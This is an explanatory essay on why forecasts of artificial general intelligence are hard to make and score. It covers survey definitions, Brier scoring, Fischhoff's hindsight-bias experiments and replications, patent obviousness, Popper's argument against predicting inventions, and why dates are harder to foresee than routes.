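# Hindsight and the difficulty of predicting when and how artificial general intelligence will arrive

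## What a forecast of artificial general intelligence claims and how it is scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive and which methods will lead to it. The arrival dates they published in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050 and beyond. With other technologies, too, the people closest to the work have often misjudged the date, the steps or both, although the steps look like an obvious sequence once the technology works.

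*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted in the autumn of 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They were asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems that carry a million-dollar reward. The combined answer was 27 years, or about 2050. Work with AI produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. A historian could now easily make that result look predictable, although it did not look that way to the researchers in 2023.

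Almost every forecast of this kind uses the same few terms. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training adjusts the strength of the links between them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly about world events.

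### Whether, when and by what route

Someone who predicts "AGI by 2030" is making at least two claims, that AGI will arrive at all and that it will arrive by 2030. Usually they also make a third, implicit claim about which methods and discoveries will lead to it, and in what order.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports separate forecasts for the first two, from a panel survey in April and May of that year. The institute first asked how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. The institute then asked in what year this would happen, assuming it does, and the median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

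It is tempting to quote the 2050 alone, but it rests on the assumption. A person who held exactly these views would give AGI a chance of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050, and would not reach even odds until the late 2050s. (The medians of a whole panel do not combine quite so neatly, so the sum is only an illustration.)

A forecast can also be right about the date and wrong about the route, or the reverse. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast known as Biological Anchors. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. Cotra estimated how fast the available compute was growing and how much of it AGI might need, using the human brain as one guide, and calculated when the available compute would reach that amount. Her estimate was around the 2050s.

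In February 2026, the Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* rated Cotra's predicted route highly, because progress since 2020 had come from more compute and better use of it, but judged the predicted date about twenty years too late. The judgment about the date calls for some caution, because there is no agreed arrival date and the old forecast can only be compared with newer ones. Still, if forecasts were scored on dates alone, Cotra's would do poorly, and one that named the right year but expected a wholly different kind of machine would get full marks.

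### What counts as arrival

Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin titled a 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* to set their ambitions apart from ordinary AI research, as TRT World's *What's AGI, the AI frontier that promises super-intelligence in machines?* recounts. Definitions of AGI have multiplied since. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told TRT World that the differences between them mattered little while AGI was far away but become relevant as it gets closer.

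Definitions of artificial general intelligence differ widely. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures this with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

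Surveys of researchers more often use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues defined it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, regardless of adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery, which many definitions of AGI leave out. HLMI does not mean the same thing in every survey. In a survey from 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used it for *human-level* machine intelligence, which only required machines to match the median paid worker at "almost all" economically relevant tasks, meaning more than 90%.

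The wording of a question can move the forecast date by decades. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked one group about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and another about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047, and the second's in 2116.

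That gap of 69 years is odd, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain it, but they noted two differences between the groups. The second group had first answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, which may have made full automation seem more remote, and only the first group was told to assume no major disruption to science. The gap probably comes partly from how the questions were asked and partly from what respondents took the event to be. The 2047 date often given as what "AI researchers expect" is the answer to only one of the two questions.

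In mid-2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and the first "general" AI in November 2030. This gap is smaller and easier to understand, because the second question has stricter conditions. According to Longterm Wiki, these include a very hard Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person, and enough robotic skill to assemble a model car.

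Forecasters may also have different moments in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the first existence of a capable system, probably inside the company that built it, from its use in ordinary products and from its measurable effect on the economy or on security. A computer scientist who expects the first such system in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

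### Probabilities, medians and the Brier score

Careful forecasters give the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, or probabilities for several dates. The median date is the one by which they give the event a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average crossed 50%. For HLMI, the averaged curve crossed 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so a newspaper could accurately describe the same forecast as "possible by 2027" or "expected in 2047".

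A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen: of all the things that person calls 70% likely, about 70% should occur. Calibration is one part of accuracy. The usual measure of accuracy as a whole is the Brier score, after Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who devised it for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains the simple form for events that either happen or do not:

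Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A person who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose an event happens. One forecaster had given it 10% and another 70%. The first has an error of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and the second an error of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Had the event not happened, the errors would have been 0.01 and 0.49. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and every figure here would double.)

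The reason for squaring has to do with honesty. Brier was worried about weather forecasters who worked out which forecast would please the scoring system, instead of working out the weather. Let p be the chance that a forecaster really believes in and f the one that the forecaster announces. The error to expect is then

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecast. The second is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters minimize their expected error by announcing the probability they believe. Someone who believes 70% can expect an error of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.30 if they say 100% to sound decisive.

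The forecaster who scored 0.81 may still be a good one. Suppose that person is perfectly calibrated and gives a 10% chance to each of ten different events. One of them should happen, for an error of 0.81, and nine should not, for an error of 0.01 each. The average is 0.09, which is an excellent score even with the one large error. The other forecaster may be someone who says 70% about everything. The outcome is some evidence in the second forecaster's favor, since that forecast gave it seven times the probability, but one outcome is not enough to distinguish a calibrated forecaster from a lucky one.

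Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low takes a series of forecasts, because a single outcome can't show it. Brier compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed and found that it rained only half the time when the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

The survey answer about mathematics, a median of 27 years, left half the probability for earlier dates. A proof after three years is only one piece of evidence against that forecast, and how surprising it is depends on how much probability the forecast gave to the first three years.

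### One event with no track record

Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI is a one-time event with no resolved forecasts, so there is no series on which to measure a forecaster's calibration. They add that a forecaster who is well calibrated on short, well-specified questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. Large surveys do not solve this problem. The question on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2023 survey drew 1,714 answers, but a single event will settle them all.

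Waiting separates good forecasts from bad ones only slowly. If 2027 ends without high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a person who gave it a 10% chance by then will have a squared error of 0.01, and a person who gave it 2% will have a squared error of 0.0004. Both forecasts will look good, although the first person thought HLMI was five times as likely as the second did.

Some forecasts don't specify what would settle them. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether that prediction can be scored, notes that the review is unusual in scoring its own past predictions. It counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Under its rule, a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, but "AGI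 2027" has no conditions to which the rule could be applied.

How to define AGI is now a practical question. In December 2026 the leading AI systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are language models that also work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks on a computer with little help. The evaluator METR reported in November that public models complete about half of the (mostly software) tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress, though the experts were the closest. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that come without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test set-up and 99.9% in one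 that preserved its reasoning between steps, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The heads of some companies have nonetheless said that AGI is here, without naming a definition or a test.

Evidence about how well people forecast AGI therefore has to come mostly from their other forecasts and from how they reason. Psychologists have run experiments on how knowing an outcome affects a person's judgment of how foreseeable it was, and philosophers have argued over whether anyone can predict an invention without already having made it. Historians have reconstructed what experts expected before powered flight, the nuclear chain reaction and fusion power, and other researchers have scored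 collections of old technology forecasts. The evidence closer to AGI includes predictions of machine intelligence since 1950, the routes researchers expected compared with the one they took, surveys and panels, models that calculate a date, and the 2026 dispute over whether AGI has already arrived. The collections contain many forecasts with known outcomes, but few concern anything like AGI, while the surveys and models address AGI directly but have no settled outcomes to be scored against.

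## Experiments on how knowing the outcome changes judgment

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was. Historians had long suspected themselves of it but had only anecdotal evidence. Baruch Fischhoff tested it in three experiments, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Most later research on the bias builds on these experiments.

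### The experiments of 1975

In the first experiment, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they probably didn't know about. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and included facts that favored each side. The Gurkhas numbered only some 12,000, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

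The students were randomly assigned to five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a sentence that gave a different one of four possible endings as what had really happened. The British won, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated the probability of each ending, with the four estimates adding up to 100%. The table shows the average estimates from the English-speaking students, with 20 in each group.

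| Ending | Probability from the group with no outcome | Probability from the group that read this ending | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of a British victory rose from 0.51 (0.338/0.662) to 1.34 (0.572/0.428), a factor of 2.6. The first of the middle columns adds up to about 100%, as it must, but the second adds up to 171%, so the four groups cannot all have been right about how strongly the same short passage supported each ending.

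Other students read about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 or about one of two patients in psychotherapy. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and on average the odds roughly doubled. British victory, the example that people usually quote, had the largest rise, at 23.4 points, and the smallest was 3.6.

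Fischhoff called this effect "creeping determinism", the sense that a reported outcome was *relatively* inevitable. Only about 2% of the students who had read an outcome gave it a probability of 100%. The rest still thought things could have gone differently, though less easily than the uninformed students did.

He also found that the less likely an outcome had seemed to the uninformed group, the more its estimated odds grew when people read that it had happened. If that holds for inventions, hindsight will most distort judgments about the most surprising ones. But part of the pattern may be a statistical artifact, because chance errors that make the starting odds too low also make the growth look too large.

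Knowing the outcome also changed how much the students thought each fact in the passage had mattered, which they rated on a seven-point scale. In a group of Hebrew speakers, those who had read of a British victory gave the officers' hard-won caution 5.8, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.1. The first group gave the difficulty of finding the enemy in the mountains 5.7, and the second gave it 3.7. Fischhoff compared this with Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor, in which she argued that the warning signs were easy to pick out from the irrelevant ones only after the attack. A historian of technology likewise knows the outcome when choosing, from thousands of old papers, the few that led to later advances.

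In the second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 other students the passages with an ending attached and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still rated that ending 9.2 percentage points more likely, on average, than students who had not been told it. This gap was only slightly smaller than in the first experiment, and the rating was higher in 13 of 16 comparisons. The exception was the Gurkha passage, where students trying to ignore a British victory gave it a 29.8% chance, against 29.4% from students who had never read of one. Fischhoff attributed the weak result to sampling error, which is plausible with groups of 15 to 20. He also reused the uninformed answers from the first experiment, so students were not randomly assigned to the two sides of each comparison.

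The third experiment did not have this weakness. Fischhoff divided a class of 94 into groups, told some of the groups an ending, and asked everyone to guess how students elsewhere, who did not know what had happened, had answered. Historians do something similar when they ask what people expected at the time. Students who were told an ending guessed, on average, 8.7 points higher for that ending than students who were told none.

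### Learning from an outcome and misjudging it

Raising a probability after learning the outcome is sometimes reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four wars just like this one, two of which the Gurkhas won, and who now hears that they have won a fifth. By a simple count, their chance of winning such a war goes from 50% to 60%. The judge has learned something about mountain warfare and should take it into account.

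Whether the rise is legitimate depends on which question the judge is answering. The latest result is evidence about "How likely are the Gurkhas to win a war of this kind?", but it should not affect the answer to "How likely did it look beforehand?", which depends only on what people knew at the time. The first experiment left some doubt about which question the students were answering. The second and third left none, and the students' answers could be checked against those of students who had not been told the outcome.

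The same distinction applies to inventions. Once a machine works, anyone may conclude that it had been closer than it looked. To conclude that the experts of the time should have known this, one would need evidence that was available to them and would have persuaded someone who did not know the outcome.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Psychologists now use "hindsight bias" for three effects that can occur together or separately. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, describe them as distorted memory of one's earlier judgment, the impression that the outcome was inevitable, and the impression that one could have foreseen it.

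Distorted memory is the easiest effect of hindsight to demonstrate, because researchers can compare what people remember with what they wrote. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people for the probability of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. Too many of the events they had originally called extremely unlikely happened, but almost none of the events they remembered calling extremely unlikely did. A forecaster who checks his calibration from memory may therefore underestimate how often events surprised him.

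An impression of inevitability is a belief about the event ("it had to happen"), while an impression of foreseeability is a belief about oneself ("I saw it coming"). The two can move in opposite directions. In one experiment that Groß and Bayen describe, people who had suffered an imaginary loss on a risky share rated the loss as *less* foreseeable afterwards than before, perhaps to avoid blaming themselves. A person can also consistently believe that powered flight was inevitable and that nobody in 1890 could have predicted when it would arrive or which machine would achieve it.

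*Hindsight Bias* (Blank, Musch and Pohl, 2007) reports experiments on timing. In some, a blurred picture slowly became clear, and people who already knew what it showed thought they had been able to recognize it much earlier than they really had. Other people misjudged when the solution to an anagram or a puzzle had become obvious to them. These results are arguably closer to the history of technology than the Gurkha war experiment is, because they concern when someone could have seen the answer.

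Fischhoff's preferred explanation for the bias was that people fit an outcome into what they already know as soon as they hear it, so effortlessly that they do not notice any change. He also suggested that people may reason backwards from the outcome, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit never meets the wrong turns. Or they may start from a probability of 100% and adjust it down too little. Others have added motives such as protecting one's self-esteem. According to Blank and colleagues, no single theory explains all the findings, probably because more than one process is involved.

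Groß and Bayen note that an outcome seems more inevitable when people have a good explanation for it. Histories are meant to explain outcomes, so a good history of a technology may make its arrival seem more certain than a bare date would.

Another view is that the bias is a side effect of learning. When people learn the right answers to questions they have already attempted, they update what they know about the subject, then use the updated knowledge to reconstruct what they used to think. In a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, people who showed the bias also made better estimates of things they had not been asked about before. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* set out to replicate that study. On this view, the updating is useful and does harm only when people use the updated knowledge to judge the past.

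### Whether the results hold up

Other researchers have repeated the second experiment, in which people try to ignore what they know, with conflicting results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran a very close replication with 890 people and found the bias. The FLoRA replication atlas, in its record of *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, gives the average effect as d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within a group. If the answers follow a bell curve, this means that a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 66% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

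Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12, or about 53% on the same measure.

The atlas lists a second failure, by Pinto in 2024, but it may be the same study as the first, because the two abstracts share an almost identical sentence. *Inaction Inertia Effect* (Borborema, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) lists Leonardo Restani Seda Pinto as a co-author, and a conference listing of the same paper gives his name as Leonardo Seda. If he is the author in both cases, the count is one success and one failure, rather than one success and two failures.

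Whether the smaller sample could explain the failure depends on how the Brazilian team divided it. With five equal groups, as in the original design, each would have had about 86 people, and a comparison of two groups would detect a true effect of 0.60 about 97% of the time. If the team also divided people among the four stories, each group would have had about 22 people, and the comparison would detect that effect only about half the time. But a small sample makes an estimate less precise without pushing it towards zero, and the pooled estimate used everyone. Seda and colleagues give an interval of 0.07 to 0.37 around their estimate of 0.12. This is probably a misprint, since the interval is not centered on 0.12 and excludes zero, but even its upper end is well below 0.60. Translation, or differences between the original and Brazilian participants, may have contributed to the failure.

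Evidence for the bias also comes from many other studies. Blank and colleagues counted more than 150 articles and chapters on it by 2007, as well as two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. They described the bias as ubiquitous, with examples from medicine, elections, economics and the courts. Chen's team also repeated a 1977 experiment in which people judged the possible results of scientific studies, such as whether a chemical would strengthen or weaken a hurricane. With 608 people, they found an effect of 0.40, according to the atlas's record of *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022), a smaller study with the same kind of scenario, found an effect of 0.36 between people who knew the result and people who did not. The bias is real, but its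 size varies a good deal, and in some samples it may be too small to notice.

### What reduces it

Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, and that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspectives might do better. The usual way to try this is to ask people to "consider the opposite" by imagining how things could have turned out differently and explaining why. Blank and colleagues report that such instructions have sometimes worked better than warnings, though shrinking the bias by much typically takes great effort.

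Salmen and colleagues got a more encouraging result with 90 students, most of them women in their twenties. Students who could see the outcome but were trying to ignore it judged it 58.9% likely on average. When the researchers showed them the same story without the outcome and asked again, the average fell to 49.2%, close to the 49.8% from students who had never seen the outcome. Evidently, students who knew the outcome could still judge the story without it. But they had read an explanation of hindsight bias at the start, so they may instead have worked out that the researchers now wanted a lower number. When 64 of the students answered again two weeks later, their judgments followed the answers they had given last.

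Historians have a better remedy in records made before the outcome. Beyth and Fischhoff could measure the distortion in people's memories of the Nixon forecasts only because they had the original answers. For a technology, historians can use dated predictions, letters and grant applications, or recordings such as those made secretly of captured German nuclear physicists at Farm Hall in 1945. These records protect against false memory, but knowing the outcome can still affect which ones a historian chooses to read.

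### Patents and obvious inventions

United States law bars patents on inventions that were already obvious, to keep trivial inventions out of the patent system. *Nonobviousness* (Karshtedt, 2021) explains that obviousness depends on the state of the field at a particular moment, which under current law is the date of the application. A court may have to judge what was obvious on that date many years later, with the invention in front of it.

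Gregory Mandel, a law professor, asked participants whether an invention would have been obvious, when only some of them knew that it had been made. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, found a stronger hindsight bias than he had anticipated, and stronger than researchers had found in other legal decisions. Explicit warnings to jurors did not reduce the bias.

*Patently Non-Obvious II* (Mandel, 2007) reported a second set of experiments, which examined how people judge obviousness under the rules courts had laid down. One rule, from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, required some suggestion, teaching or motivation to make the invention before it could be found obvious. That rule was then being challenged before the Supreme Court in *KSR v. Teleflex*. Mandel recommended deciding obviousness separately from the rest of the case, which he regarded as the only known cure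 for hindsight bias.

In 2007 the Supreme Court instead widened the circumstances in which a court can find a patent obvious. Holte and Sichelman (2019), in *Cycles of Obviousness*, compared decisions from before and after the ruling and found a substantial increase in findings of obviousness. Mandel, in *Another Missed Opportunity*, had argued that the ruling failed to take hindsight seriously and would leave decisions biased. The increase fits that prediction but is weak evidence for it, because a looser standard would lead even unbiased judges to find more patents obvious.

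Mandel's critics include Lunney and Johnson, who re-examine his experiments in *Not So Obvious After All* and treat hindsight and hindsight *bias* as separate things to test for. The distinction is fair, because someone who sees a finished invention gains real information about the problem, namely that it had a solution, and perhaps a simple one. But the legal question concerns a date before anyone had that information, so a juror who uses it gives the wrong answer, even if the reasoning is sensible.

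### From the laboratory to the history of technology

The patent experiments are the nearest of these to the question of whether people could have seen a technology coming, since they at least concern inventions. Even so, a patent case usually turns on one step, taken at a known date. The route to a major technology has many steps, and if hindsight inflates each of them the errors multiply. Suppose that a route had five independent steps, each of which looked like an even bet in advance. The chance of the whole sequence was then about 3%. Double the odds of each step, as Fischhoff's students did on average for a single outcome, and the chance becomes 13%. (None of these experiments tested a chain of steps, so the sum shows only what would follow if the effect carried over.)

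People write many more books about technologies that worked than about those that didn't, an imbalance that Fischhoff's experiments avoided by treating true and false endings equally. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who accused historians of "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". Even a reader with a perfect memory and no hindsight bias would get a misleading idea from such books of how often promising lines of research succeed.

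These experiments don't show that technologies are unpredictable. An average shift of 11 points is modest, and if a development looks 95% likely in retrospect, correcting for a bias of that size would still leave it likely. Some developments look obvious afterwards because they were fairly obvious at the time, and only forecasts made then can show which ones.

*Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* (Silverstein, 2025), a dissertation that set out to test whether hindsight bias makes people more confident in their later judgments, found no earlier empirical evidence that it does. Fischhoff had argued that people who underestimate how often they were surprised will see little reason to change the way they think, and will go on being surprised. That is a natural worry about anyone who finds the recent history of AI straightforward and then gives a confident date for artificial general intelligence.

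Fischhoff gave the uninformed students a list of four possible endings that included the true one, so they only had to judge how likely each was. Forecasters of technology seldom have this advantage, because they may have to think of an invention before they can judge how likely it is.

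## Whether inventions can be predicted in principle

The philosopher Karl Popper believed that nobody can foresee new knowledge, and that this makes a science of the future impossible. He made this argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against the belief that history follows laws people can use to work out what must come next. Marxism was his main target. According to *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995), he wanted to take away the intellectual support for revolutionaries who thought they were removing obstacles to the progress of history.

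### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* lays out Popper's argument in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of history can support such predictions.
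5. Historicism aims at a theory of that kind, so it fails.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

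Popper accepted that this was not a proof, but he published one in *The Open Universe* (1982). He argued that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine that predicts the answer it will reach has to do the calculation first, so the prediction is ready no sooner than the answer. The argument does not rule out prediction by someone who is further ahead. A company with a secret result can predict quite well what will appear in next year's journals, but humanity as a whole has no such predictor to consult.

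In 1972 the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre lectured on why people cannot predict social affairs as they might predict physical ones, according to the blog post *Alasdair MacIntyre* (2021). In his book *After Virtue* (1981) he applied the idea to inventions. He imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting that somebody will soon invent the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe a rim, a hub and an axle. The forecaster has then invented the wheel, so nobody else can invent it later.

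### What a forecaster can still know

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. But the definition doesn't establish that such knowledge exists. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the right answer to a question whose right answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such question.

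The objection undermines Popper's claim to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons". It does less to undermine the practical point that inventions are hard to predict, since Mises Wire accepts that earlier generations failed to anticipate an enormous amount and that ours will probably do the same. How much people can know about an invention in advance is then an empirical question, and the answer depends on what they are trying to predict about it.

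MacIntyre's example is persuasive partly because a wheel is so simple that a good description of one also explains how to make it. This isn't true of most modern inventions. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without understanding how to build a set, because they described it by what it would do. The usual definitions of AGI also specify what a system must be able to do and leave its workings open, so a person can predict AGI without inventing it. But if Popper and MacIntyre are right, nobody can write out beforehand the discoveries that lead to it.

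A forecaster can also reason about the effects of an invention without knowing its design. Someone in 1900 who assumed that moving pictures would reach people's homes could have worried about the future of theaters. Estimating the probability of an invention doesn't require knowing its design either. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn this year without knowing which ones, and a research director who has seen three projects in ten succeed can give the next one a 30% chance without knowing what it will find. Estimating a rough date is harder because the forecaster needs some idea of how fast the field is moving and how far it has to go.

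Popper allowed for much of this. He said that his argument ruled out predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge affects the outcome, and that economists, for example, could still test theories by predicting what would happen under given conditions. New technology depends heavily on the growth of knowledge.

In *Predictions* (2009), Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, ranks predictions by difficulty. He considers single events particularly hard to predict, and notes that the collapse of the Soviet Union surprised the experts. He finds predictions that extend a stable trend into the near future the most defensible, and also accepts ranges of outcomes with probabilities. One of his own safer predictions was that the governor of Illinois, Rod Blagojevich, would leave office within six months. The state senate removed him two weeks later. That prediction required a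 good understanding of known people and their interests, but it didn't depend on anyone making a discovery. The arrival of AGI is a single event that does depend on discoveries, so a precise date for it is among the hardest predictions on Little's scale, even when a forecaster derives it from a trend.

### Why the destination is easier to foresee than the route

In a blog post, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress, distinguishes achievements, such as the first flight across an ocean, from new methods, such as releasing energy by nuclear instead of chemical reactions. Several methods may lead to the same achievement, so a prediction of the achievement can come true in more ways than a prediction of a particular method.

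Suppose a machine requires solutions to four sub-problems, and researchers have three approaches to each. Every approach has a 30% chance of working, independently of the others. All three approaches to a sub-problem fail with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, so researchers solve it with probability 65.7%. The chance that they solve all four is 0.657⁴, or about 19%. But if someone names one approach to each sub-problem and predicts that this combination will work, the chance that they are right is only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

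Even a combination that would have worked may not be the one that people use. If a machine requires solving four sub-problems, and each has three working approaches, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. If engineers adopt the first working approach they find for each sub-problem, and are equally likely to find any of the three first, then each combination is equally likely to be used. A forecaster who knew for certain that the machine would arrive would still have only a 1 in 81 chance of predicting the combination. The table shows how this chance changes with fewer or more approaches.

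| Approaches to each sub-problem | Chance that all four are solved | Chance that one named combination works | Chance of naming the route taken, if the machine arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 19% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 61% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

As researchers find more approaches to an invention, it becomes more likely that someone will succeed but harder to guess how. A forecast that something will be invented is therefore not necessarily bad just because it is vague about the method.

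The advantage depends heavily on the approaches being independent. If the three approaches to each sub-problem share a hidden flaw, so that they all work or all fail, three are no better than one and the 19% falls back to 0.8%. A common cause can also raise the odds. If cheap computing would help with all four sub-problems, they will tend to be solved together, and the chance of solving all four can rise as high as 65.7%. An unnoticed fifth sub-problem with the same odds would cut the 19% to 12%, and Popper's argument applies to it directly, since people cannot list a difficulty they have not yet discovered.

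After the machine works, a history of it will describe the four approaches that succeeded, one for each sub-problem. It will leave out the other eight, including any that would have worked if someone had pursued them for longer. Readers will then see four sensible steps and may wonder why nobody predicted them, even though they were one of 81 possible combinations at the time.

Predicting a date is harder still, because the machine can't be built until the last sub-problem is solved. Suppose each of the four sub-problems independently has an even chance of being solved within ten years. The chance that researchers solve all four by then is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If the chance of solving an unsolved sub-problem is the same every year, the chance of having solved all four reaches 50% only after more than 26 years. A forecaster who judges every sub-problem correctly can therefore still be badly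 wrong in concluding that the machine is about ten years away.

### The right invention in the wrong decade

Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, argues in *Timing Technology* that people often foresee what will be possible and desirable but seldom foresee when. He starts with *The Media Lab*, a 1988 book by Stewart Brand about a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reading it decades later, Branwen found that the laboratory's researchers had described much of ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s, including the uses of a pocket-sized computer, but hardly any of them became rich from these ideas. General Magic, a company founded in 1989, had almost the same vision of small networked touchscreen devices, but Apple and Google had most of the success, many years later.

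Virtual reality took even longer. People foresaw it in the 1950s, and entrepreneurs and governments spent heavily on it long before it worked well. Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, blamed the cost of sensors, displays and batteries. No virtual reality laboratory could have solved that problem alone, because small, sharp screens became cheap only after manufacturers had made billions of smartphones. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus and sold it to Facebook in 2014, said that somebody could have built his headset for about $500 in 2008, but nobody was paying attention. If he is right, the cost of parts explains the decades of failure but not the last few years of delay, which would have been even harder to forecast.

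An investor can lose as much by being early as by being wrong. The backers of Pets.com were right that Americans would buy dog food online, but their shares still became worthless. Chewy, which sells much the same thing, later had billions of dollars in revenue. The blog post *Timing is Everything* (2009) gives the example of Java applets, small programs that ran inside a web page. Sun Microsystems used them in 1995 to pursue its correct prediction that users would get software over the internet when they needed it. The infrastructure was not ready, and web applications succeeded in a different form a few years later.

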